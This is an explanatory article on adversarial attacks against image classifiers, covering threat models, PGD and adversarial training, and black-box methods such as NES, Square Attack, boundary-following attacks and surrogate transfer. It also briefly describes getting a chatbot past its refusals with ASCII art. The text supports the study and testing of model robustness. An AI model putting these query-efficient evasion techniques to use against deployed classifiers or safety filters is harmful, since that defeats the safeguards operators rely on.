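# Unstructured black-box adversarial attacks, and why defences tuned to white-box tests fail against them

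## Threat models: what an attacker knows and which inputs are allowed

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that researchers showed in 2004 that such inputs could beat the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

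In the best-known image case, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a vision classifier misread the signs. In similar cases, a stop sign has been classified as a speed limit sign, though any driver would still see a stop sign. In a text case, a chatbot that refuses a request containing a forbidden word may answer the same request when the user draws the word in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the two prompts mean the same thing and that the chatbot should have treated them alike.

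The two attacks differ in what the attacker had to know and how far the input departed from an ordinary one. The sticker attack belongs to a family that uses a model's internals to compute the pattern, while an attacker can type the ASCII art without access to them. The stickers cover a few patches of a sign and leave the rest unchanged, whereas the ASCII art replaces a word with a block of characters that shares only the word's meaning.

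A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, resources and permitted inputs. The goal may be untargeted (any wrong label counts) or targeted (the model must label a cat as a dog, for example). Resources include computing power and the query budget, which is the number of inputs the attacker may submit to the model. Most of what follows concerns knowledge and permitted inputs, which vary independently. People often conflate the two because the most common test combines full knowledge with a very narrow set of inputs.

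### Access to the model

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings its designers chose). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. On 9 November, NIST (2026) opened a draft successor to the March 2025 report for comment. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which are AI systems that take their own actions. Comments close on 18 December, so the March 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

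The official definitions are slightly awkward for studying robustness. An attacker who downloads a model's weights but not its training data counts as gray-box, yet can compute every gradient. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and it is the most useful thing an attacker can have. Most papers on attacks therefore call an attack white-box if it uses the model's weights and gradients, and black-box if it works only from the model's outputs or from another model.

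Black-box attackers can have different levels of access. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) sorts attacks by what each one needs, and the table below follows that scheme with one simplification.

| Access | What the attacker gets from the target | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and architecture, and so gradients, scores and labels | Follow the gradient |
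| Score-based (black-box) | A probability or other score for every label, one query at a time | Estimate the gradient from changes in the scores |
| Decision-based (black-box) | Only the final label or answer | Search for the boundary where the label flips |
| Transfer without queries (black-box) | Nothing, though the attacker may hold some of its training data | Build the attack on a surrogate model, then use it on the target |

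A mixed attacker, who has part of the training data and can query the target model for labels, can relabel that data with the target's answers and train a surrogate on the result. Mahmood and colleagues call this an adaptive black-box attack because the surrogate learns to imitate both the target and its defence.

Testing against a white-box attacker is standard even if most real attackers see only an interface. Vassilev and colleagues explain that white-box access is a very strong assumption, which lets testers examine the system in the worst case. Weights also leak, and some developers publish them. A defence that depends on secret weights cannot protect a model that is released openly.

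### Permitted inputs

Write an image as a list of pixel values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and write $S(x)$ for the set of altered versions that the attacker may submit in its place. The most common choice of $S(x)$ is a norm ball: all inputs within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, by some chosen measure of distance. With the L-infinity norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the ball is

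$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Under the L∞ norm, an attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon = 8$, a pixel with value 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The L2 norm instead limits the straight-line distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images, which lets an attacker change a few pixels by a large amount. The L0 measure limits how many pixels change.

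The ball is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose it for that purpose in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that did most to establish this convention, and added that fuller notions of perceptual similarity were an important direction for research. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes many pixel values near edges by far more than 8, though no viewer would notice. A large enough ball also includes images that nobody could classify. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every digit into the same flat gray square.

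The ball is still convenient, because a computer can instantly check whether an image lies inside it. If the ball is small, every image in it has the same correct label as the original, so nobody has to label the new images by hand.

A second way to specify $S(x)$ is to list the allowed transformations, such as rotations up to some angle or shifts up to some number of pixels. This set is also explicit, and a tester can search it, but most of its members lie outside any small norm ball.

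The third option is to allow any input. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set up a contest in which attackers could submit any unambiguous input, and won if the model gave it a wrong label with high confidence. They could use small pixel changes, rotations, or simple guess-and-check, where the attacker keeps trying inputs until the model gets one wrong. The inputs had to be unambiguous because an input that need not be close to a labelled original can't simply take that original's label, so people have to judge what it shows before anyone can call the model wrong.

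Attackers outside the laboratory seem to behave much more like the third kind than the first. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, which passed the cases it was unsure of to human analysts. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, and none had used optimization. Cropping is not a small change in the L-infinity sense. However, one study of one product isn't enough to establish how attackers behave in general, and a sample of uncertain cases leaves out any attack that fooled the detector completely.

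The perturbation ball is harder to use for text, even in principle. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but no word lies a thousandth of the way from "open" to "close". A tester also wants to keep the meaning of a passage fixed, and there is no agreed way to measure how much meaning has changed.

### What "unstructured" means

"Unstructured attack" is not a standard term. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for it or for the two closest terms, "unrestricted" and "unforeseen". It defines an adversarial example as a *modified* testing sample, which, read strictly, would exclude an input that an attacker created from scratch.

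Papers on images usually call these attacks "unrestricted", but the word's meaning varies between papers. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) uses it for attacks that are not limited to a "small and rather artificial subset" of the possible inputs, namely perturbations of fixed size. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), a generative model synthesizes the images, so they have no original. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate unrestricted adversarial images, criticizes this imprecision and proposes a formal definition in which the attacker transforms an original image in a way that no Lp norm (the family that includes L2 and L-infinity) characterizes, and the change must be imperceptible. This definition conflicts with the 2018 usage because it requires an original image.

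An attack is "unforeseen" if the defender neither trained nor tested against its type, even if it is easy to define mathematically. In an early test of this sort, Mądry and colleagues used L2 changes to attack networks trained only against L-infinity changes. Their MNIST network kept good accuracy even when the changes were large enough that the altered digits might confuse a person, but this result depends on how well the gradient search could find damaging changes.

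The useful sense of "unstructured" overlaps with both. It covers any attack not confined to a small, mathematically specified set of changes or to a known template, such as a stock prompt that circulates among people trying to get round a chatbot's refusals. An unstructured attack need not be black-box, since an attacker with the target's weights can use them to steer a generative model towards images that fool the target. A black-box attack can also be structured, as when the attacker stays inside a norm ball. But attacks are often both unstructured and black-box, because a person with only a chat window has no gradients to follow and no reason to stay inside a norm ball.

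### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose a classifier $f$ faces $n$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Its robust accuracy over the permitted set $S$ is the share of images that it still classifies correctly under every permitted change:

$$\text{RA}(f, S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \in S(x_i) \,\big],$$

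where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Nobody can try every $x'$ in a ball with thousands of dimensions. A tester instead runs some attack $A$, which returns one candidate $A(x_i)$ from $S(x_i)$ for each image, and counts how often the classifier survives:

$$\text{Acc}_A(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(A(x_i)) = y_i \,\big] \ \ge\ \text{RA}(f, S).$$

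A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better search might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof, which a few methods can supply for some inputs and norms.

Accuracy against a weak attack can be far higher than accuracy against the strongest attack allowed. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, but it had used only a weak, one-step attack. At that size, an attacker can turn every image the same gray, and no classifier can then tell the ten digits apart with much better than 10% accuracy.

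Attack success rate looks at the same event from the attacker's side. For untargeted attacks it is usually

$$\text{ASR}(A) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(A(x_i)) \ne y_i \,\big],$$

where $C$ is the set of images that the model classified correctly to begin with. Some papers divide by all attempts instead, and the choice matters. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, got 87.3% of clean images right and 45.8% right under attack. Over all images, the attack left 54.2% misclassified. If the images that were wrong at the start stayed wrong, the success rate on the rest was about 47.5%. With a chatbot the formula changes again, because there is no correct label: someone has to decide whether each answer was forbidden, and whether the attacker gets one try per request or a hundred.

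### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The attack behind that 45.8% was projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack within a norm ball. It uses a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, whose value grows as the model with weights $\theta$ does worse at giving input $x$ the label $y$. The attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it.

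The attacker starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. Each pixel then moves by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the step has carried any pixel outside its permitted range, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection". In symbols,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

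where $\Pi$ is the projection and $t$ counts the steps. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 in a ball of size 0.3, enough to travel from the centre to the edge and still have steps left for adjustment. The older fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

Reported robustness depends on how hard the tester searches for failures. With the same perturbations allowed, the same MNIST network had an accuracy of 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps of PGD with 20 random starting points. These figures are from 2017 and are too old to indicate what defences can do now.

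Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the data as it comes. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each example:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each image in a training batch, updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels, and repeats the process. With the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update takes roughly eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Accuracy on clean images also falls, from 95.2% for a normally trained network to 87.3% for a robust one of the same design.

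The formula is appealing because a small inner maximum guarantees that no permitted change can fool the model on that example, whatever method the attacker uses. But PGD only approximates the maximum, since the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball and gradient methods can get stuck on a low one. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It ended on many different peaks, but their heights were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They also conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist where gradient methods do not find them. The evidence was good for their networks and their ball, but the loss of another defence, perhaps one with a strange architecture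 or a random step in the middle, may not have peaks of such similar height.

Training must also use a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large $\varepsilon$, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of examples but had no robustness to PGD.

### Why white-box security should be enough

The formula for robust accuracy doesn't include the attacker's access, which affects only how hard it is to find a permitted input that fools the model, not whether one exists. A white-box attacker can also do anything a black-box attacker can. They can ignore the gradients and query a private copy of the model for scores or labels, with no query limit, or train a surrogate and use it to build a transfer attack. So a defence that is secure against every white-box attacker within a given set of inputs is also secure within that set against every black-box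 attacker with the same computing power.

Mądry and colleagues predicted that their guarantee would be even stronger against transfer attacks, and their results were consistent with this. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% against white-box PGD and 64.2% against PGD examples built on an independently trained copy of itself.

Yet defences that pass white-box tests have fallen to black-box attacks. Mahmood and colleagues note that in cryptology, security against a stronger attacker implies security against a weaker one, but that this principle does not always hold in machine learning. The logic is still valid, but the premise that these defences are secure against white-box attackers is false. That security would require a model to withstand every possible search that uses its weights, whereas papers normally report only that it withstood a few particular searches over one set of inputs.

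The inference can therefore fail in two ways. The search in the white-box test may have been poor, most often because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Or the later attacker may have used inputs that the test excluded. Checking whether the successful input lies inside $S(x)$ usually shows which happened. If it does, the reported robust accuracy was too high, and a better white-box search could have exposed the error. If it lies outside, the reported figure may have been correct for its ball, and more searching inside that ball would not have revealed the weakness.

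## How attacks work without access to the model's internals

Projected gradient descent uses the model's weights only to compute the gradient, so an attacker without them can still carry out every other step. The most direct black-box attack follows the same procedure but estimates the gradient from the model's outputs.

Suppose the target returns a probability for every label, and let $F(x)$ be the probability of the label the attacker wants. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount $h$, submits the image and notes the probability, then lowers the same value by $h$ and does it again. The slope for that pixel value is approximately

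$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is an image with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. This central difference is accurate, but it costs two queries per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so one gradient costs 6,144 queries. A 224 × 224 colour photograph, a common input size for larger classifiers, has 150,528 values and costs 301,056.

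Since PGD needs a new gradient at every step, forty steps on the photograph would take about 12 million queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that one commercial image classifier charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, altering a single photograph would cost about $29,000. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gives the limit on Google's image service as 1,800 requests a minute, at which rate the attack would run for more than four and a half days. These prices and limits are old, but expense and delay on this scale are why so much research on black-box attacks has gone into saving queries.

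### Estimating the gradient from scores

Ilyas and colleagues cut the cost with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general technique for optimizing a function whose gradient is unavailable. Instead of changing the pixel values one at a time, the attacker changes all of them at once in a random direction. At each step the attacker draws $m$ directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$, each a list of independent Gaussian random numbers, submits the image shifted a little way along each direction and a little way against it, and computes

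$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the shift, 0.001 in their experiments on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Over such a short distance $F$ is usually close to a straight line, so the difference in brackets is about $2\sigma$ times the slope of $F$ along $u_i$. The estimate therefore weights each direction by how steeply the probability rises along it, with a negative weight if it falls, and the average over many draws approaches the true gradient. The attacker then feeds $\hat g$ to PGD in place of the true gradient.

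Estimating the gradient from 50 directions takes 100 queries, whether the image has 3,072 values or 150,528. (Ilyas and colleagues' pseudocode implies this count, though their text gives only 50 queries for each estimate.) The estimate is noisy. When the number of directions $m$ is far smaller than the number of pixel values $d$, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{m/d}$. This is about 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 image, an angle of 83 degrees, and about 0.018 for the 150,528-value photograph, an angle of 89 degrees. At 90 degrees, the estimate would carry no information about the gradient. Nearly all of each step is therefore perpendicular to the true gradient. The attack still works because the perpendicular parts are random and largely cancel over hundreds of steps, while the small parts along the gradient add up.

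In the main test, the researchers attacked Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet, which is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of 1,000 photographs, they picked a wrong label at random and allowed changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value. With a cap of a million queries per image, 99.2% of the attacks produced the chosen label.

Commercial services often don't return a full list of probabilities. For a service that reports scores only for its top few labels, Ilyas and colleagues started the attack from a photograph of the target class instead of the original photograph, so that the target label was already on the list. The attacker then alternates between moving the image towards the original, as far as the label will stay on the list, and using NES steps to raise the label's score. With only the top label and its score visible, this succeeded on 93.6% of images, with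 a median of 49,624 queries. The same method made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers "dog", with changes of up to 0.1.

When the service returns labels without scores, the attacker can estimate a score by submitting 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and recording how often, and how high on the list, the target label appears. Each probe in the NES sum then needs 50 queries, so even 50 probes take 2,500 queries per step. This version of the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

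NES is vulnerable because it relies on tiny differences between scores. If the service rounds its probabilities, two nearby images may get identical scores, and the gradient estimate is then zero. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) pointed out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that a developer can also spoil the estimate by adding randomness to the model, and that some robust training methods leave the scores almost flat around each image. SPSA, a similar method that draws random signs instead of Gaussian numbers, relies on the same differences.

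### Random search on scores

An attacker who can see the model's scores can change the input, keep the change if the scores improve, and undo it if not, all without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) showed that this crude procedure beats gradient estimation by a wide margin if the attacker chooses the changes well.

The attacker tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Once it falls below zero, the model has misclassified the image. Successful attacks under the L-infinity norm usually use the whole allowance at nearly every pixel value, so Square Attack considers only images in which each value has moved up by $\varepsilon$ or down by $\varepsilon$, apart from clipping at black and white. The first query is the original image overlaid with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with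 a random sign for each colour. After that, every step goes as follows:

1. Pick a square at a random position in the image.
2. For each of the three colours, pick a sign at random and set the whole square to the original values plus or minus $\varepsilon$.
3. Submit the result. If the margin has shrunk, keep the change; otherwise go back to the previous image.

Each step uses one query. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. On a 224 × 224 photograph, they start about 50 pixels wide and are 3 pixels wide by the 8,000th query of a 10,000-query budget. In the L2 version, the attacker erases the change in one square window to allow a larger change in another.

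Squares work well against convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time. These networks slide small square filters across the image, and for a given number of altered pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. When they scattered the altered pixels at random and gave each its own sign, the attack needed 401 queries on average. Using squares with one sign per colour reduced the average to 91. Starting from stripes instead of random noise reduced it further to 73, and cut the median from 26 to 11.

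These counts are for untargeted attacks, which are much easier than the targeted ones in the NES experiments, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. In the untargeted tests, Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries against Inception v3, compared with 957 for an NES-style method with better prior assumptions about gradients. Against VGG-16, another convolutional network, Square Attack's median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded, before the attacker had learned anything about the network.

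Random search checks only which of two margins is smaller, not by how much, so it can still work when scores are badly scaled or gradients are misleading. It still needs the margin to change, so if the target returns only a label, the attacker can't tell a useful square from a useless one until the label flips. The theory is also weaker than the results, because the convergence proof covers a variant with an independent sign at each pixel and ignores the limits of the ball.

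*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes RIBA, an attack that makes more use of each query result than Square Attack, which uses it once, to accept or reject a square. The RIBA attacker keeps a probability distribution over possible perturbations, samples one, submits the altered image and stores the resulting score. A network with a single hidden layer of six units learns from the stored results to predict the score of a perturbation. Between queries, the attacker updates the distribution 120 times using these predictions.

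Krone and colleagues ran both attacks against the same undefended models, with a limit of 10,000 queries. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another.

| Target and permitted L-infinity change | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
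| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3 on ImageNet, 0.05 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, 0.05 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA's clearest win is on the model and dataset that its designers used to tune it, so that result probably overstates its advantage a little. On ImageNet, each attack does better on some measures. Square Attack's median query count more than triples from the convolutional network to the transformer, which Krone and colleagues attribute to its striped starting pattern, designed for convolutional filters. RIBA does better on the hardest images. On the 5% that were hardest for each attack against Inception v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. RIBA can also submit several guesses at once. With eight images per call, it needed about 24 calls on CIFAR-10,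 although it submitted more images in total.

So an attacker who sees full scores can expect an untargeted attack on an undefended classifier to succeed within a few hundred queries. The naive method's 12 million queries do not indicate how difficult the attack is.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

Labels give an attacker far less information. Nearly every small change to a correctly classified photograph returns the same label, so the attacker can't tell which changes came close to working. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting from an image that the model already labels differently and working back towards the photograph.

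An untargeted attack starts from random noise, redrawn until the model gives it some label other than the photograph's. A targeted attack starts from any image in the target class. The attacker then takes a random sideways step that leaves the image's distance to the original photograph unchanged. If the image still has a wrong label, the attacker takes a small step towards the photograph and checks again. The attacker undoes any step that brings back the correct label. Repeating this process moves the image along the boundary between the correct and wrong labels while bringing it closer to the photograph, and the attacker can stop whenever it is close enough.

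The attacker also uses the answers to set the length of the steps. A smooth boundary is nearly flat over short distances, so about half of all short sideways steps from a point on it stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer than half do, the steps are too long for the local curvature and the attacker shortens them. If half or more do, the attacker lengthens them. The search ends when the steps towards the photograph have shrunk to almost zero.

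Against ResNet-50, the attack's final perturbations were smaller than those from Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and slightly larger than those from DeepFool, another white-box method. But full convergence took about 1.2 million queries per image, or 11 hours at 1,800 queries a minute. DeepFool needed 7 forward passes through the network and 37 backward passes to compute gradients. An attacker who only wants a change that people will overlook can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the attack started from an image of a dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only a tiger cat, but the model still classified the image as a dalmatian.

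Much of the waste comes from rejected steps, which cost queries and leave the image where it was. Chen and colleagues used the rejections as data. Their HopSkipJumpAttack repeats three stages:

1. Binary search along the line between the current image and the original photograph finds a point very close to the boundary.
2. The attacker submits $B$ copies of that point, each shifted a tiny distance $\delta$ in a random direction $u_b$, and computes

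$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b ,$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the copy gets a label the attacker wants and $-1$ if it doesn't.

3. The attacker steps along $\hat v$, deeper into the wrong-label region, halving the step until the label holds. The next binary search then meets the boundary at a point closer to the photograph.

The sum has the same form as the NES estimate, with votes in place of score differences, and at the boundary it points on average in the same direction as the true gradient. Away from the boundary it is useless because every copy gets the same label, so each round starts with a binary search for the boundary. The search never lands exactly on it, so the attacker subtracts the average vote from each vote, which reduces the noise when more copies fall on one side than the other.

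Chen and colleagues used 100 copies in the first round and $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. The binary search takes about 26 queries on a 224 × 224 photograph. So 1,000 queries are enough for around five rounds, and 20,000 for around forty. The table gives the median L2 distance between the original and attacked versions of 100 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target model.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
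|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| A chosen wrong label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

If the perturbation is spread evenly over the image, a distance of 9.75 changes each pixel value by about 6 levels out of 255, and a distance of 0.84 changes it by about half a level. Five rounds of label-only search are therefore enough to find a faint untargeted perturbation for a typical photograph.

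Targeted attacks are harder. After 20,000 queries, their median distance from the original image was still 10.95, compared with an average of 0.96 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Chen and colleagues suspected the starting image was the cause, since an arbitrary picture from the target class may lead the search into a poor region of the boundary that small steps can't escape. Boundary methods also fail if the model's answers near the boundary are random, because the binary search then converges on the wrong place. An operator may also notice thousands of nearly identical images arriving from one account.

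Brendel and colleagues attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, and found them harder to attack than the ImageNet networks. A few perturbations were as small as those for the ImageNet networks, but most were orders of magnitude larger, and some left visible noise.

### Searching in low frequencies

NES and the boundary methods choose each pixel value in a random direction independently, so a typical direction looks like television static. Guo, Frank and Weinberger argued in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) that this wastes queries. They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradual shading to fine pixel-by-pixel texture. The attacker draws random weights for the broadest waves, sets the other weights to zero, and converts the result back into pixels, which produces a random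 direction made of soft blotches.

If the attacker keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each dimension, a 224 × 224 photograph has 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 free values instead of 150,528. By the rule for NES, an estimate from 50 random directions in that smaller space is about 82 degrees from the part of the gradient that lies inside it, compared with 89 degrees in the full space. The smaller space is useful only if it contains adversarial examples, so Guo and colleagues checked with a white-box attack confined to it. The attack succeeded on every image, though its mean squared change was about two and a half times as large as in the full space. With only 147 free values, the success rate dropped to 56%.

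Restricting the search to low frequencies reduced the median number of queries for a targeted NES attack on ResNet-50 from 22,389 to 12,444. For this attack, Guo and colleagues kept half the frequencies in each dimension, a milder restriction that leaves 37,632 values. The median for an untargeted Boundary Attack fell further, from 4,020 queries to 1,128, with the attacker trying several cut-offs on each image and dropping the least successful. Some of this second reduction came from changes unrelated to frequency, because the modified attack also fixed the length of the sideways step and checked the label once per round instead of twice. The NES comparison, which shows a reduction of a little under twofold, is a better measure of the effect of low frequencies.

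Smooth patterns also survive processing that removes fine noise. Guo and colleagues put JPEG compression in front of the classifier, and in another test reduced each colour channel to 3 bits, or eight levels. The ordinary Boundary Attack made no progress against either defence, because small pixel-level changes disappear before they reach the model. The low-frequency version succeeded against both within 30,000 queries, without using any information about which one was in place.

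### Building the attack on a surrogate

NES, Square Attack and the boundary methods need new queries to the target for each image. A transfer attack queries the target only to train a surrogate model, and the attacker can then use the surrogate's gradients on any number of images. Earlier transfer attacks needed a large labelled training set. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) removed that requirement by using the target's outputs as labels.

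The attacker starts with a handful of images of the right general kind, such as ten examples of each digit, and chooses a network suited to the task. They submit the images to the target, train the surrogate on the labels that come back, and then enlarge the set. For each image $x$, with $\tilde O(x)$ the label from the target, they add a new one,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\tilde O(x)}(x)\big),$$

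where $F_{\tilde O(x)}$ is the surrogate's score for that label and $\lambda$ is a step of 0.1. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes fastest, which is where it most needs correcting. The attacker sends them to the target for labels, retrains the surrogate and repeats. When Papernot and colleagues tried random noise for the extra images, the surrogates failed to learn. Finally, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the result to the target.

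The set doubles every round, so $n$ starting images become $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ after $\rho$ rounds. Starting with 100 digits, six rounds require 6,400 labels. To stop the doubling, Papernot and colleagues let the set grow normally for the first few rounds, then generated new images from only a fixed number of randomly chosen ones in each later round. Three normal rounds from 100 digits, followed by three rounds of 400 new images each, would require 2,000 labels.

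The researchers attacked a digit classifier that an online service, MetaMind, had trained automatically and whose architecture they never saw. They built one surrogate starting from 150 MNIST test images and another starting from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. FGSM examples made on the first surrogate fooled the target 84.24% of the time, and examples made on the second fooled it 78.72% of the time. Repeated doubling expanded the first surrogate's 150 starting images to 9,600, all of which the target labelled. The researchers used this surrogate to attack 10,000 images, so they needed fewer than one training query per attacked image.

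The setting was easy for the attacker. The images were simple digits, the attack changed pixel values by up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and any wrong label counted as a success. The target also misread about 5% of digits without any attack. On traffic signs, a harder task, 64% to 69% of the examples transferred at the same $\varepsilon$.

Transfer becomes unreliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label on a large, varied dataset. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on a Clarifai model in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred, even though the attacker had built them on several ImageNet networks at once. A failed transfer gives the attacker no score to improve and no boundary to follow. The attacker learns only that the surrogate matches the target less closely than they guessed.

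### Why attacks transfer

It is odd that transfer works at all, given that the two networks may have different weights, different layers and different training images. Most explanations start from the gradients. Suppose the attacker takes a step of L2 length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of the surrogate's loss $L_S$. For small steps, the loss of the target, $L_T$, changes by about

$$\Delta L_T \approx \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla L_T \rVert_2 \cos\alpha ,$$

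where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The attack transfers well if the target's loss is steep and the gradients roughly agree. They don't have to agree closely. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between the gradient and a random direction is typically about 0.0026, so a surrogate with a cosine of only 0.1 is nearly forty times better than a blind guess. Papernot and colleagues did find that their surrogates' gradients correlated with the target's.

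The formula separates the steepness of the target's loss, which depends on the target alone, from the angle, which depends on both models. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, likewise traced transfer to two main factors, the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the surrogate. Vulnerability corresponds to steepness, so a target whose loss hardly rises in any direction is hard to attack from any surrogate. The surrogate's complexity affects the angle. A very flexible surrogate can have many small local bumps in its loss, and the target may not share the one an attacker climbs.

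A surrogate model's accuracy seems to matter less than one would expect. On MNIST digits, examples from a surrogate with 67% accuracy transferred nearly as well as those from one with 81%. On traffic signs, examples from the least accurate of three surrogates transferred at least as well as those from the other two. The attacker needs a surrogate whose decision boundaries are similar to the target's near the images under attack, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that.

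Shared design is another likely cause of transfer. Papernot and colleagues tried nine surrogate architectures against one convolutional target. Transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%, and the biggest drop came from removing the convolutional layers, although they described the effect of the choice as limited. Square Attack's stripes also suggest that design matters. They contain no information about any particular network, yet they defeat some convolutional classifiers at the first query and seem to help less against transformers. Convolutional networks therefore seem to have a common weakness, which a convolutional surrogate would share with its target.

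Similar training data could have a similar effect. Two networks trained on the same kind of photographs may both rely on faint patterns that predict the label but that people ignore, and a perturbation that adds such a pattern would mislead both. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence here doesn't show how much each contributes. They also suggest why targeted attacks are harder to transfer. An untargeted attack only has to move the input out of the region that the model labels correctly, and the same perturbation can do this in two models even if they then assign different wrong labels.

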